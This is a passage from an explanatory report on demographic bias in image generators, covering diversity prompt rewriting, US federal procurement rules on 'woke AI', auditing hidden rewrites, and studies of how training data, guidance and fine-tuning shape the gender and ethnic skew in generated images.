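| No added instruction | 64.9% | 63.7% |
| First diversity instruction | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| Second diversity instruction | 56.4% | 60.8% |

The instructions raised the average number of categories that DALL·E 3 got wrong per picture by a little over 0.5. The true effect of rewriting could be larger, because OpenAI's API probably rewrote the prompts in the first row too. Both models made many errors without any added instruction, so a historically inaccurate image doesn't prove that someone tried to diversify it.

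Wan and colleagues found that adding a diversity instruction to the prompt lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy. When a language model first looked up the facts on Wikipedia and added them to the prompt, accuracy rose to between 68% and 70%, higher than with no diversity instruction.

OpenAI tests for what it calls ahistorical and unrealistic bias, using prompts that don't state a race or sex but have only one expected answer, such as "the founding fathers". It reports that the people in the images match that answer 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o. OpenAI expects the model to comply if a user explicitly asks for a Black founding father, so the test penalises only changes that the user didn't request.

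The test is most useful alongside the entropy scores described earlier. A model could get the founding fathers right by drawing white men for every prompt, but with zero entropy, or it could reach high entropy by varying everyone and get the founding fathers wrong. GPT-4o improved on both measures, which is good evidence that OpenAI increased variety for vague prompts without making this kind of error more common.

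This result is weaker evidence that GPT-4o handles history well, because OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used and the test covers only groups that were demographically uniform. The test can't show whether a model leaves Black sailors out of a crew that included some, or makes them the majority. OpenAI also says that GPT-4o "saturates" the test, so later models would need a harder one to show much improvement.

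### The US order on "woke AI"

The false images had political consequences more than a year later, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. The order cites a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the founding fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. It doesn't name Gemini. Google gave a different explanation, that the tuning had a legitimate purpose but lacked exceptions.

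The order covers what federal agencies buy, not what companies offer to the public. It tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritise historical accuracy.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into outputs, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

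Contracts must require vendors to comply. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor didn't fix a violation within a reasonable time, the vendor pays for removing the system. Vendors can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The order directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

The order's list of objectionable practices includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could easily describe prompt rewriting. The order makes an exception for judgments that users can see, so a hidden diversity instruction seems riskier for a vendor than one the product displays. But the order defines a large language model as one that produces "natural-language responses", so its rules don't automatically cover image generators, the source of its first example.

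The White House budget office partly closed that gap in December 2025 with guidance from its director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask language-model vendors for a usage policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. For image tools, agencies should use the same guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request. An agency could therefore obtain a company's rewriting instructions, but the guidance doesn't require agencies to request or publish them.

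Federal buyers have since begun applying the policy in different ways. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued purchasing guidance supporting both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). In late September, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, lets the government test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and gives contractors seven days to report any change that materially increases bias.

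### What users and auditors can see

OpenAI's disclosure of prompt rewriting has varied by product. DALL·E 2 users had to infer the added words from signs in the generated images. With DALL·E 3, the API returned the rewritten prompt, and OpenAI listed "prompt transformations" among its safeguards. Its list of safeguards for GPT-4o's image generation includes refusals and the blocking of prompts and images, but not rewriting. This omission doesn't show that OpenAI stopped rewriting prompts, especially since the later ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a mode that reasons about a basic prompt before generating an image.

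A product can also draw on context that isn't in the prompt. When Hammad and Sowah used WhatsApp with a Pakistani phone number to ask Emu for images of a politician, 86% contained a Pakistani flag. With a Ghanaian number, the flags were Ghanaian. Meta had not confirmed that it used such information, and the researchers couldn't tell how it reached the model.

Hidden rewriting makes it hard for an auditor to tell whether the image model has changed. If the model follows every added word, the share of women in its images is:

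share of women = f × t + (1 − f) × d

The share of women in the images depends on how often the software rewrites prompts, how often those rewrites ask for a woman, and how often the model draws women when the prompt is not rewritten. Suppose an audit finds 34% women. The model might draw 34% without any rewriting, or it might draw only 10% while the software rewrites 60% of prompts and asks for a woman in half of those. In the second case, a company could raise the figure to 50% without retraining the model by rewriting every prompt, and an outsider could mistake this for the effect of new training data. A test must control or record the rewriting to separate its effect from that of the training data.

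*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes a rewriter that lets the user choose the reference distribution, such as the US workforce or the world's population. A language model looks up the figures and divides the request into prompts for each group. The system saves the original prompt, every rewritten version, the percentages and their sources, so an auditor could compare the people requested with the people drawn. Users would also control a choice that OpenAI and Google made for them, but only where statistics exist. For "a happy person", the language model must report that it has no demographic data, so someone still has to decide who the picture should show.

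## How much of the skew comes from the training data

Prompt rewriting does not change an image model's own associations. Developers who promise more diverse training data hope to change them, assuming that the model learned them from its data. Testing that assumption requires counting who appears in the data and under which captions, but web-scraped collections don't come with labels for the people in them. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues did this count for LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of the LAION-5B dataset used to train early Stable Diffusion models, and compared the results with the images the models generate.

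### Two hundred million labelled people

Detection software found 277 million people in the roughly 376 million image-caption pairs the researchers could download. They dropped every figure less than 30 pixels wide or high, because software can't label such small ones reliably. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

To label the people in the dataset by apparent sex, the team first had three vision-language models classify a sample of 3 million. It then chose 100,000 of these people, nearly all of whom the three models had labeled the same way, and used most of them to train a classifier for the whole dataset. The classifier was right 97.2% of the time on images held back from training, and 95% and 90% of the time on two other collections.

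Men made up 42% of the people and women 35%. The rest were people whose sex was unclear or who shared a box with someone of another sex. Among people whose sex was clear, about 55% were men. That imbalance is far too small to explain why Stable Diffusion drew women as only 3% of judges in Bloomberg's audit. If the data are responsible for that result, it must be because of which people appear with which words.

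The captions pair some words with certain groups much more often than with others. Girrbach and colleagues searched them for 63 words related to crime. Relative to their share of the whole dataset, men appeared 57% more often in the matching images, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, or about three times the expected rate. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. A model that learned these pairings could draw a Middle Eastern man for "terrorist", as Stable Diffusion seemed to do when Bloomberg tested it.

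### From captions to pictures

The researchers then tested whether such pairings predict what a model draws. They started with 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took three steps:

1. They found every caption containing the word and kept those whose images showed only women or only men. The share showing women was the dataset's figure for that word.
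2. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 the prompt "A picture of a sailor", or the equivalent, until they had 100 images of a single person whose sex was clear, or had made 500 attempts. The share of women was the model's figure.
3. They plotted the two figures against each other for all the words and fitted a straight line.

The correlation was 0.80 for both models. R², a measure of how well a line fits, was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The team ran a similar test on CLIP, the kind of model that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, by measuring whether each word lay closer to pictures of women or of men. R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 in that test, depending on which pictures they used.

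These are strong results for a method that only counts captions. Someone who knows how often women appear with "sailor" and "client" in LAION-400M can guess fairly well which word will produce more images of women.

### What an R² of 0.64 means

R² compares the line's errors with the errors of a much cruder guess, the average for all words:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

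An R² of 0.64 means that the dataset's figures account for 64% of the variance in the share of women drawn for each word. This makes the fit sound tighter than it is, because variance is a squared quantity. The typical error is √(1 − 0.64), or 60%, of what it would be without those figures. If the share of women typically differs from the average by 30 percentage points, the line's predictions will typically be off by 18 points.

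It is tempting to read the figure as saying that balanced data would remove 64% of the bias, but R² can't show that. Two invented models make the difference clear:

| Share of women | Nurse | Teacher | Engineer | Forecast for any job after balancing the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Both models have an R² of 1, because a straight line predicts every figure perfectly. But for every job, the share of women in model A's images is 20 percentage points lower than in the dataset, and this gap would remain after a developer balanced the data. Model B exaggerates any imbalance in the dataset, so balancing the data would remove its skew. R² measures how closely a model's figures follow the dataset's from job to job, so it doesn't reflect a shift that is the same for every job.

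The forecasts in the table also depend on the dataset's pictures causing the skew, which a correlation can't establish. OpenAI trained early Stable Diffusion's text encoder on a different set of web images. Both collections presumably contain more male than female engineers, so some of the skew could come from the encoder and still correlate with the pictures in LAION-400M.

Two other features of the test lower R². Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so LAION-400M only approximates their training data, and the share measured for a word with few captions is imprecise. The models could therefore match their actual training data more closely than an R² of 0.64 indicates. The result supports the premise that data matter a great deal, but it does not show how much a particular change to the data would reduce skew.

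### No answer yet for ethnicity

The same test was inconclusive for ethnicity, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. The classifier labelled about 28% of people in the dataset as white, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. It found no clear sign of ethnicity for more than half. At those rates, 100 people pictured with a given word would include only about seven labelled as Black, and fewer from any other non-white group. Chance could easily double or halve such a small number. Annotators also agree much less about ethnicity than about sex, which adds to the noise.

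This gap is serious because many of the promises developers make concern ethnicity and culture. For example, Stability AI's plan for models trained on data from particular countries depends on a link between training data and output that nobody has yet measured at this scale.

*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in image generators, offers some indirect evidence. All the tested models leaned towards stereotypes, whereas a shortage of Black people in the data would, on its own, make a model show too few of them whatever the prompt. *BiasIG* concludes that the data contain social stereotypes as well as unequal numbers of people from different groups. It examined only outputs, not training images, so it can't trace a stereotype to its source. But its result fits LAION-400M, where Black people are scarce overall but overrepresented in images with crime-related captions.

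### The amplification paradox

Bloomberg's comparison with the US workforce did not show whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the skew in its training data or merely copies it. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar compared the balance of men and women in the model's pictures of occupations with the balance in the training images whose captions mention those occupations. The model seemed to amplify the skew considerably. But the captions tended to be detailed, while the test prompts were short and did not specify sex. Once the researchers accounted for this difference, much of the amplification disappeared, though some remained, as Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) explain in *How I Met Your Bias*.

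An invented dataset shows how captions can create the illusion. It has 1,000 pictures of doctors:

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption states the person's sex | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Caption says only "doctor" | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| All pictures | 400 | 600 | 40% |

Web authors might well write "female doctor" more often than "male doctor", because they mention what they think readers won't assume. A model that has learned this dataset perfectly will draw about 17% women when asked for "a doctor", since the prompt resembles the captions in the second row. An auditor who compares that with the 40% in the bottom row will report 23 points of amplification, even though there is none relative to the captions that match the prompt.

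Whether a study finds amplification can therefore depend on which training images it uses for comparison. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, cite an earlier study by Felix Friedrich and colleagues that did find amplification over LAION-5B. That study selected training images by their similarity to the prompt, whereas Seshadri and colleagues searched captions for keywords, which can miss relevant images whose captions don't name the job.

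The paradox weakens the claim that models exaggerate the skew in their data, and so strengthens the case that the data cause it. It also makes the skew harder to fix. If a developer added 300 pictures captioned "female doctor" to the invented dataset, women would make up 54% of all the doctors, but still only 17% of those whose captions don't specify sex. Real models apply some of what they learn from one caption to others, so the new pictures might help a little, but captioning them "a doctor" should help much more.

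### What the caption counts leave out

Girrbach and colleagues' linear fit leaves a little over a third of the variance between words unexplained. Some of that may come from the same mismatch, because they counted every caption that contained a word, no matter how much other detail the caption included. Fitting curves instead of a straight line raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Indirect associations are another possible cause, since a model can learn about a word from the other words that appear with it. Suppose few captions mention "surveyor", but many of those that do also mention "construction site", and most pictures captioned "construction site" show men. A model could come to draw surveyors as men even if the pictures of surveyors were balanced. A developer who counted the women in pictures captioned "surveyor", or who balanced the dataset one job at a time, would miss this.

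The text encoder may also add skew before image generation begins. *LightFair* (2025) measured how close CLIP's encoding of 80 occupations was to the average picture of a man and the average picture of a woman in each job. "CEO" was closer to the men and "nurse" to the women. The larger the difference between the two distances, the more skewed the 500 images that Stable Diffusion generated for the job were. For six occupations, the study also compared the skew in the text with the skew in the finished images, and found that the image network increased it. This comparison is less reliable because distances between pieces of text and distances between pictures may not share a scale.

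Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, used different measures and likewise concluded that the diffusion stage adds bias of its own.

Park and colleagues had the language models inside newer image generators turn their internal representations of neutral job prompts back into words. The resulting text often mentioned a person's sex or other traits that the prompt hadn't, and these traits matched the generated images 64% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance if the text and images both mostly depict men, but it suggests that the traits are partly determined before the image network runs.

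An encoder learns its associations from data too, so skew from the encoder still comes from training data, though that data may belong to someone else. If a developer diversifies the pictures used to train the image network but keeps a ready-made encoder, the encoder's associations stay the same.

Training could distort the mix even if the data were perfect. To test this separately from the effects of text and guidance, Zhang and colleagues trained models that use neither. They trained one on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled for 40 traits. They then generated 10,000 faces and used the same classifier to label these and a sample of the real ones. For traits with a fairly clear dividing line, such as sex, the share of faces with the trait differed between the real and generated faces by only 0.71 percentage points on average.

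Traits that come in degrees, such as smiling, changed by 3.25 points. Part of that shift reflects the classifier's cutoff between smiling and not smiling, because many faces lie close to it and a slight change in the pictures can move many of them across. A smaller diffusion model and BigGAN, an older type of generator, both differed more from their training data than the large diffusion model did.

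Celebrity portraits are a much easier subject than the whole web, and Zhang and colleagues warn against generalising from them. Still, a large network trained only on images matched its training data almost exactly, so the text and the sampling are more likely causes of any large gap between a generator and its training set.

### The same model with different settings

Sampling settings can change the skew without any change to the model. Roos and colleagues trained a generator on BFFHQ, a set of faces in which at least 95% of the people labelled young are women and at least 95% of those labelled old are men. The link between age and gender was weaker in the generated faces than in the training data when they used weak guidance and few steps, and stronger when they used strong guidance. A researcher could therefore report that the same model reduces or amplifies bias, depending on the settings.

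They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of sampling steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the steps increased. This shows that the setting affects the skew, but it isn't evidence of amplification, because the team had no figure for lawyers in the training data. Ratings of image quality levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so a developer could use fewer steps with little loss of quality. That would reduce the skew only slightly, since about 19 in 20 lawyers would still be men.

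Roos and colleagues suspect that a run with few steps makes rough errors early on, which push some pictures away from the most common result towards rarer ones. If so, a run with very many steps comes closest to what the model has learned, and ordinary settings may slightly understate its skew.

Guidance has a larger effect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split a model's total bias into two parts:

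total bias = (share at the chosen guidance − share at a reference setting) + (share at the reference setting − target share)

The first bracket is the bias that guidance adds, and the second is the bias of the model itself. If the target for a job is 50% women, and a model draws 30% without guidance and 15% at its usual guidance setting, guidance accounts for 15 of the 35 missing percentage points.

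The team generated pictures of 33 occupations at five guidance settings. On FLUX.2, a recent open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women for a given occupation averaged 15.9 percentage points. Stronger guidance usually shifted the results toward men. It increased the share of men in 96.2% of tests for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of tests for jobs that mostly women do.

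Kim and colleagues trace this to the prediction the network makes without a text prompt, which guidance pushes each image away from. On FLUX.2, images made without a prompt appear to skew towards women, so guidance pushes images towards men. Stronger guidance reduced the share of women shown in a job unless that share started at about 63% or higher. When the researchers shifted the no-prompt prediction towards men, this threshold fell to 50%.

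An effect like this could be large and still barely lower the R² that Girrbach and colleagues measured. If the images for every word are generated with the same guidance, much of the effect will be to steepen or shift the fitted line, and R² doesn't measure the line's slope or position.

Correcting the guidance for each occupation roughly halved the variation on FLUX.2, from 15.9 points to 8.4, but reduced the overall skew much less. At the worst of the five settings, the average occupation was 44.3 points away from an even split between women and men before the correction and 36 points away after it. Most of the skew therefore came from what the model had learned, which a better guidance setting could not change but new training data might.

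## What happens when the training data is changed

A developer can test whether training data causes skew by training the same model twice and changing only the data. OpenAI did this in 2022 while preparing DALL·E 2 and found a bias that its safety filters had introduced.

### A filter that removed women

OpenAI built classifiers to filter violent and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all the harmful images, even if they also removed many harmless ones, because it's easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break any rules.

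To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The copy trained on filtered data produced less explicit material, as intended, but sometimes also produced more images of men and fewer of women. For the prompt "a ceo", images from the copy trained on the full data already showed more men than women, and images from the other copy showed almost only men.

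OpenAI suspected that web images show women in sexualised ways more often than men, and that its classifiers might also flag women too readily. The filters cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%, which supported the idea that they removed more images of women.

These cuts are surprisingly small compared with the change in the pictures of CEOs. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of the mentions to about 48%. The filters may have removed pictures of female executives at a higher rate than other pictures of women, or the model may have exaggerated a small change in the data. OpenAI published no counts of the generated images, so it's hard to say which.

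### Giving the remaining pictures different weights

OpenAI explains its correction with an example. Suppose a dataset is half cat pictures and half dog pictures, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog. If the developer counts the model's error on each dog picture twice during training, the model learns as if the dataset were balanced again.

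Real images don't come sorted into categories like these, so OpenAI estimated the weights automatically:

1. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. It trained a simple classifier to guess which dataset each image came from.
3. For each image in the filtered dataset, it divided the estimated probability of "unfiltered" by that of "filtered". An image with an 80% probability of being unfiltered got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
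4. It multiplied the model's training error on each image by that image's weight.

In the example, dogs make up 50% of the unfiltered set and 33% of the filtered one. A dog picture therefore has a 60% probability of coming from the unfiltered set and gets a weight of 1.5, while a cat picture gets 0.75.

OpenAI kept the classifier weak because one that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving image the same weight, and the weighting would have no effect. A weaker classifier detects only broad categories that the filter thinned out, such as pictures of women.

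OpenAI then trained the filtered model further with these weights, and its images became much more like the unfiltered model's. In the weighted captions, the words "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original frequency.

This is good evidence that removing data can create skew and that reweighting can undo it. But OpenAI aimed only to restore the unfiltered dataset, which had already led the model to draw mostly male CEOs. It described fixing the bias in the original data as a separate and difficult problem.

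### Balancing a billion pairs

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained over 150 CLIP models, each on 1 billion image-text pairs, and varied how and when they balanced the data.

They labelled each pair for sex and occupation, using a classifier for the image and a keyword search for the caption. An algorithm then gave each pair a probability q of staying in the dataset, chosen to meet two conditions as nearly as possible:

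average of q × (s − π) = 0

average of q × (s − π) × y = 0

For women, s is 1 if the pair shows a woman and 0 if it doesn't, π is the target share, and y is 1 if the pair involves a particular job. Together, the conditions address both representation bias and association bias by bringing women's share of the whole dataset, and of the pairs for each job, to the same target. For example, if a dataset had 80 male and 20 female pilots, keeping every woman and a quarter of the men would leave 20 of each. The researchers could keep about 90% of the data overall, probably because few web pictures show someone at work.

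For some of the models, the researchers also accounted for proxies, which are things that tend to appear alongside one sex. If machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data, a model could still link pilots with men after the pictures of pilots are balanced, because a cockpit looks like a machine. They asked a language model for a list of likely proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase", and made the algorithm remove the links between these proxies and sex too.

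The test for representation bias used 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection that shows few people, and compared the average probabilities the models gave to "man" and "woman". The test for association bias used photographs of men and women and compared how strongly each model linked the two sexes with each job.

| Change | Representation bias | Association bias |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing sex and jobs | Fell | Fell |
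| Adding proxies | Fell further, especially in some larger models | Rose compared with balancing alone |
| Balancing only the last 10% of training | Fell sharply | Fell slightly |
| Training longer on unbalanced data | Little change | Rose |

Proxies help with representation bias because the test pictures mostly show objects. If briefcases appear mainly with men in the training data, a picture of a briefcase pushes the model towards "man" even when nobody is in it, and breaking that link removes the effect. But every proxy also adds conditions for the algorithm to meet with the same pool of pairs. The researchers think the links between sex and jobs got worse because the algorithm couldn't meet all the conditions and had to compromise.

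### Why the timing matters

Representation bias depended mostly on the data a model was trained on last, even when that data made up only a tenth of the training. Association bias depended instead on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of when.

A likely reason is that representation bias is one general tendency. Any picture of a person can help correct it, so a short run of balanced data contains plenty of relevant examples. Association bias consists of many separate links, and each job appears in only a small fraction of the pairs, so training must run much longer to include enough female pilots and male nurses.

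This matters for companies that plan to fix bias in post-training, as OpenAI has said it will. If image generators behave like CLIP, a short final round of balanced data could even out the overall numbers of men and women while most nurses in the images are still women. A developer that balanced its main dataset and then finished training on ordinary pictures could also bring back much of the representation bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start.

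### How much bias remained, and what balancing cost

In most of the tests, balancing made the models better at classifying objects and worse at matching pictures with captions. The researchers traced both effects to the removal of pictures of people. ImageNet contains few people, but they appear in more than 40% of the pictures in COCO, a collection often used to test caption matching.

The drop in quality disappeared when the researchers trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples of cleaner data. To test for association bias, they showed the model photographs of one man and one woman and asked which had a particular job. For each of three photograph collections, the table gives the gap between the sexes for the job where it was largest, along with two measures of quality.

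| | Unbalanced data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Gap on UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Gap on MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Finding the right COCO caption in five tries | 86.0% | 87.1% |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one sex about 69% of the time. After balancing, it still did so about 65% of the time. Between 72% and 88% of each gap remained, even though the model had trained on balanced data throughout. This test also balanced proxies, which had made association bias worse in the earlier tests, so balancing only sex and jobs might have worked better. Even so, the researchers conclude that balanced data alone isn't enough.

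### More data can have the same imbalance

Larger datasets aren't necessarily more balanced. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs and took random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, repeating pairs from the smaller datasets, so that only the number of different pairs varied.

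The extra variety didn't improve the balance between the sexes. When the largest model had to label a random ImageNet picture "male" or "female", it chose "male" 86.8% of the time with 1 billion pairs, 85.0% with 10 billion and 86.6% with 100 billion. The links between sex and occupation didn't weaken either. This is expected, since a random sample has roughly the same imbalance as the collection it comes from.

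More data did help the models recognise less common things. In one test, they had to identify the country where someone had photographed a household object. A mid-sized model got 35.9% right when trained on 10 billion pairs and 41.7% when trained on 100 billion. Rare objects may appear often enough for a model to learn them only when the dataset is huge.

The larger LAION dataset gave worse results. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en, which has 2 billion English image-text pairs. The models labeled photographs of faces from a list of options that included "human being" and "criminal". The share of Black women whose top label was "criminal" rose from 21.2% with the smaller dataset to 41.3% with the larger one. For Black men, the average score for "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

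Other studies reviewed by Girrbach and colleagues had less consistent results. In one, moving to the larger dataset doubled the skew between men and women. In another, some large models became 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals and 69% more likely to label Latino men as criminals, but some smaller models became less likely to do so.

The LAION studies don't show that size itself causes bias, because the datasets' content changed too. One study that Girrbach and colleagues review found that hateful material was more common in the 2-billion set. Google's comparison is a better test of size alone, and it found that size made no difference to these biases.

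### Where the pictures come from

Many developers keep only images with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this filtering by training SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, using either English-language image-caption pairs or worldwide pairs with the captions translated into English. They repeated each run three times.

| | English only | Worldwide, translated |
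|---|---|---|
| Recognising landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Recognising household objects around the world | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Gap in object recognition between the richest and poorest homes | 32.5 points | 27.4 points |
| ImageNet accuracy | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only model labeled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. But it scored higher on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, so a developer that relied on that test would have chosen the model that was worse at recognizing images from the rest of the world.

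Switching to worldwide data late in training improved accuracy on landmarks, and switching earlier improved it more. A model that switched for the last sixth of training reached 46.2%, which closed less than half of the gap, and one that switched for the last third reached 49.2%. The opposite order gave a better compromise between landmarks and ImageNet. A model that started with worldwide data and switched to English data for the last sixth scored 45.9% on landmarks and 70.3% on ImageNet, where the model that did the reverse scored 68.5%.

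Developers can also change the mix of languages without collecting new data. Wang and colleagues raised seven languages, including Swahili, Hindi and Telugu, from a combined 0.8% of their data to 1% each. Results improved in those languages and fell slightly in more common ones. They also tested filtering by CLIP score, the method LAION's creators used. Filtering improved results on Western benchmarks but reduced the models' knowledge of other cultures.

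These results support part of Stability AI's 2023 plan for datasets from particular countries, since a model trained on such data would probably depict local homes and landmarks better. But Pouget and colleagues distinguish this kind of cultural knowledge from social stereotypes, which they didn't measure.

### From matching pictures to drawing them

CLIP and SigLIP don't generate images, so these findings apply most directly to a generator's text encoder. The findings can't show how many women a generator would depict, and the generator's denoising network may lose old associations faster or more slowly than CLIP does.

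In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at Runway, which develops image and video generators, changed the training data for generators themselves. They combined 57 ethnicities, 170 professions, three age groups and other details into about 89,000 prompts, split almost equally between men and women. They used Stable Diffusion XL to generate pictures from the prompts, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL further on those pictures.

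They trained each model in two ways. In one version, the captions stated the person's sex and ethnicity, and in the other they left both out. The test prompts never mentioned either. Software labelled the people in the results:

| | Women | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, before | 31% | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| After training, captions without sex and ethnicity | 61% | 61% | 21% | 18% |
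| After training, captions with sex and ethnicity | 47% | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, before | 32% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| After training, captions without sex and ethnicity | 38% | 74% | 14% | 12% |
| After training, captions with sex and ethnicity | 31% | 85% | 2% | 14% |

In both models, the share of women rose more when the captions left out the person's sex, which supports the earlier point about captioning new pictures. For Stable Diffusion XL, the same pictures had no effect on that share when the captions stated the person's sex.

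A larger effect wasn't always better. Stable Diffusion 1.5 went from showing too few women to showing 61% women, although only about half of the new training pictures showed women. Esposito and colleagues count a model as fair if it shows at least 80 women for every 100 men, so this model passes easily. It would fail if the rule also required at least 80 men for every 100 women, because it showed only 64.

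It isn't clear why Stable Diffusion XL changed so much less, and the team leaves the question open. The result suggests that a dataset that works on one model may not work on its successor.

### Changing only the skin tones

Esposito and colleagues also trained separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets that differed in skin tone. After training on 11,900 pictures of people with dark skin, 81% of the people the model drew had dark skin. After training on the same number of pictures of light-skinned people, 6% did. Training on an equal mix of light, medium and dark skin gave by far the most balanced result, with 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark.

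This is some of the most direct evidence that training data control who appears in a model's images. The exact figures are less reliable, because the labelling software matched the team's judgment of skin tone on only 63.4% of a sample of 750 images, though it matched their judgment of sex 99.9% of the time. The same software also sorted the training pictures by skin tone, so the model could have learned some of the software's mistakes.

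Retraining Stable Diffusion 1.5 didn't reduce its image quality. People preferred the retrained model's faces in 64.1% of comparisons and found its pictures more realistic in 55.1%. Its score for matching prompts barely changed. Some of the improvement in quality probably came from training on a newer generator's pictures.

The synthetic pictures could introduce stereotypes of their own. The prompts described people in either "work clothes" or "ethnic clothes", so a model could learn to show people from more ethnic groups but put many of them in traditional dress, which counting skin tones wouldn't reveal.

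Fine-tuning on chosen pictures doesn't always work, either, as Zaleska and colleagues found with their relabelled images.

### Training towards a target instead of adding pictures

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further without giving it a new set of pictures to copy. Each round of training has four steps:

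1. The model draws a batch of pictures for one prompt, such as a face of an accountant.
2. A classifier estimates the sex or race of each person.
3. An algorithm finds the smallest set of changes that would bring the batch to a chosen target, such as half women.
4. Training pushes those pictures towards their new group and penalises other changes to the image.

The researchers trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. Their bias score is the average difference between the shares of each pair of groups, so a score of 0 means equal shares. For sex, a score of 0.67 means a split of about 84% to 16%, and a score of 0.16 means 58% to 42%.

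| Training target | Bias by sex | Bias by race |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Sex only | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Race only | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Sex and race together | 0.16 | 0.09 |

With 60 pictures per job, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 for sex by chance, so 0.16 is close to the best possible result. Correcting one attribute did not improve the other. A company that diversified only the ethnicity of the people in its training set might therefore leave the balance between men and women unchanged.

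For their race scores, Shen and colleagues combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group because their classifiers had trouble telling some categories apart. The training could therefore balance that group against the others even if no image showed a Latino person.

The score is calculated for each job separately, so the result also shows that a short round of training can weaken associations between sex and work. That seems to conflict with the CLIP experiments, where late training barely affected them. Shen and colleagues' training may have had more effect because it was more focused. Every prompt named a job and the method directly penalised unequal results, whereas most of the balanced data in the CLIP experiments had nothing to do with jobs.

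### Prompts the training didn't cover

The improvement was smaller on prompts that differed in form from those used in training. Shen and colleagues tested the retrained model on 40 captions from LAION that mention occupations, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." Its bias score for sex was 0.32 on these captions, twice its score on prompts like those it had trained on. Retraining reduced bias by race only from 0.39 to 0.30. Results also varied by prompt. Bias by sex fell from 0.84 to 0.03 for a chef leaning on a table, but only from 0.76 to 0.59 for a portrait of a flamenco dancer.

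Bias also fell in pictures of two people with the same job, from 0.46 to 0.26 for sex and from 0.45 to 0.14 for race, based on the largest face in each picture. The researchers didn't test pairs with different jobs, such as a CEO and an assistant, where DALL·E 3's stereotypes had reappeared.

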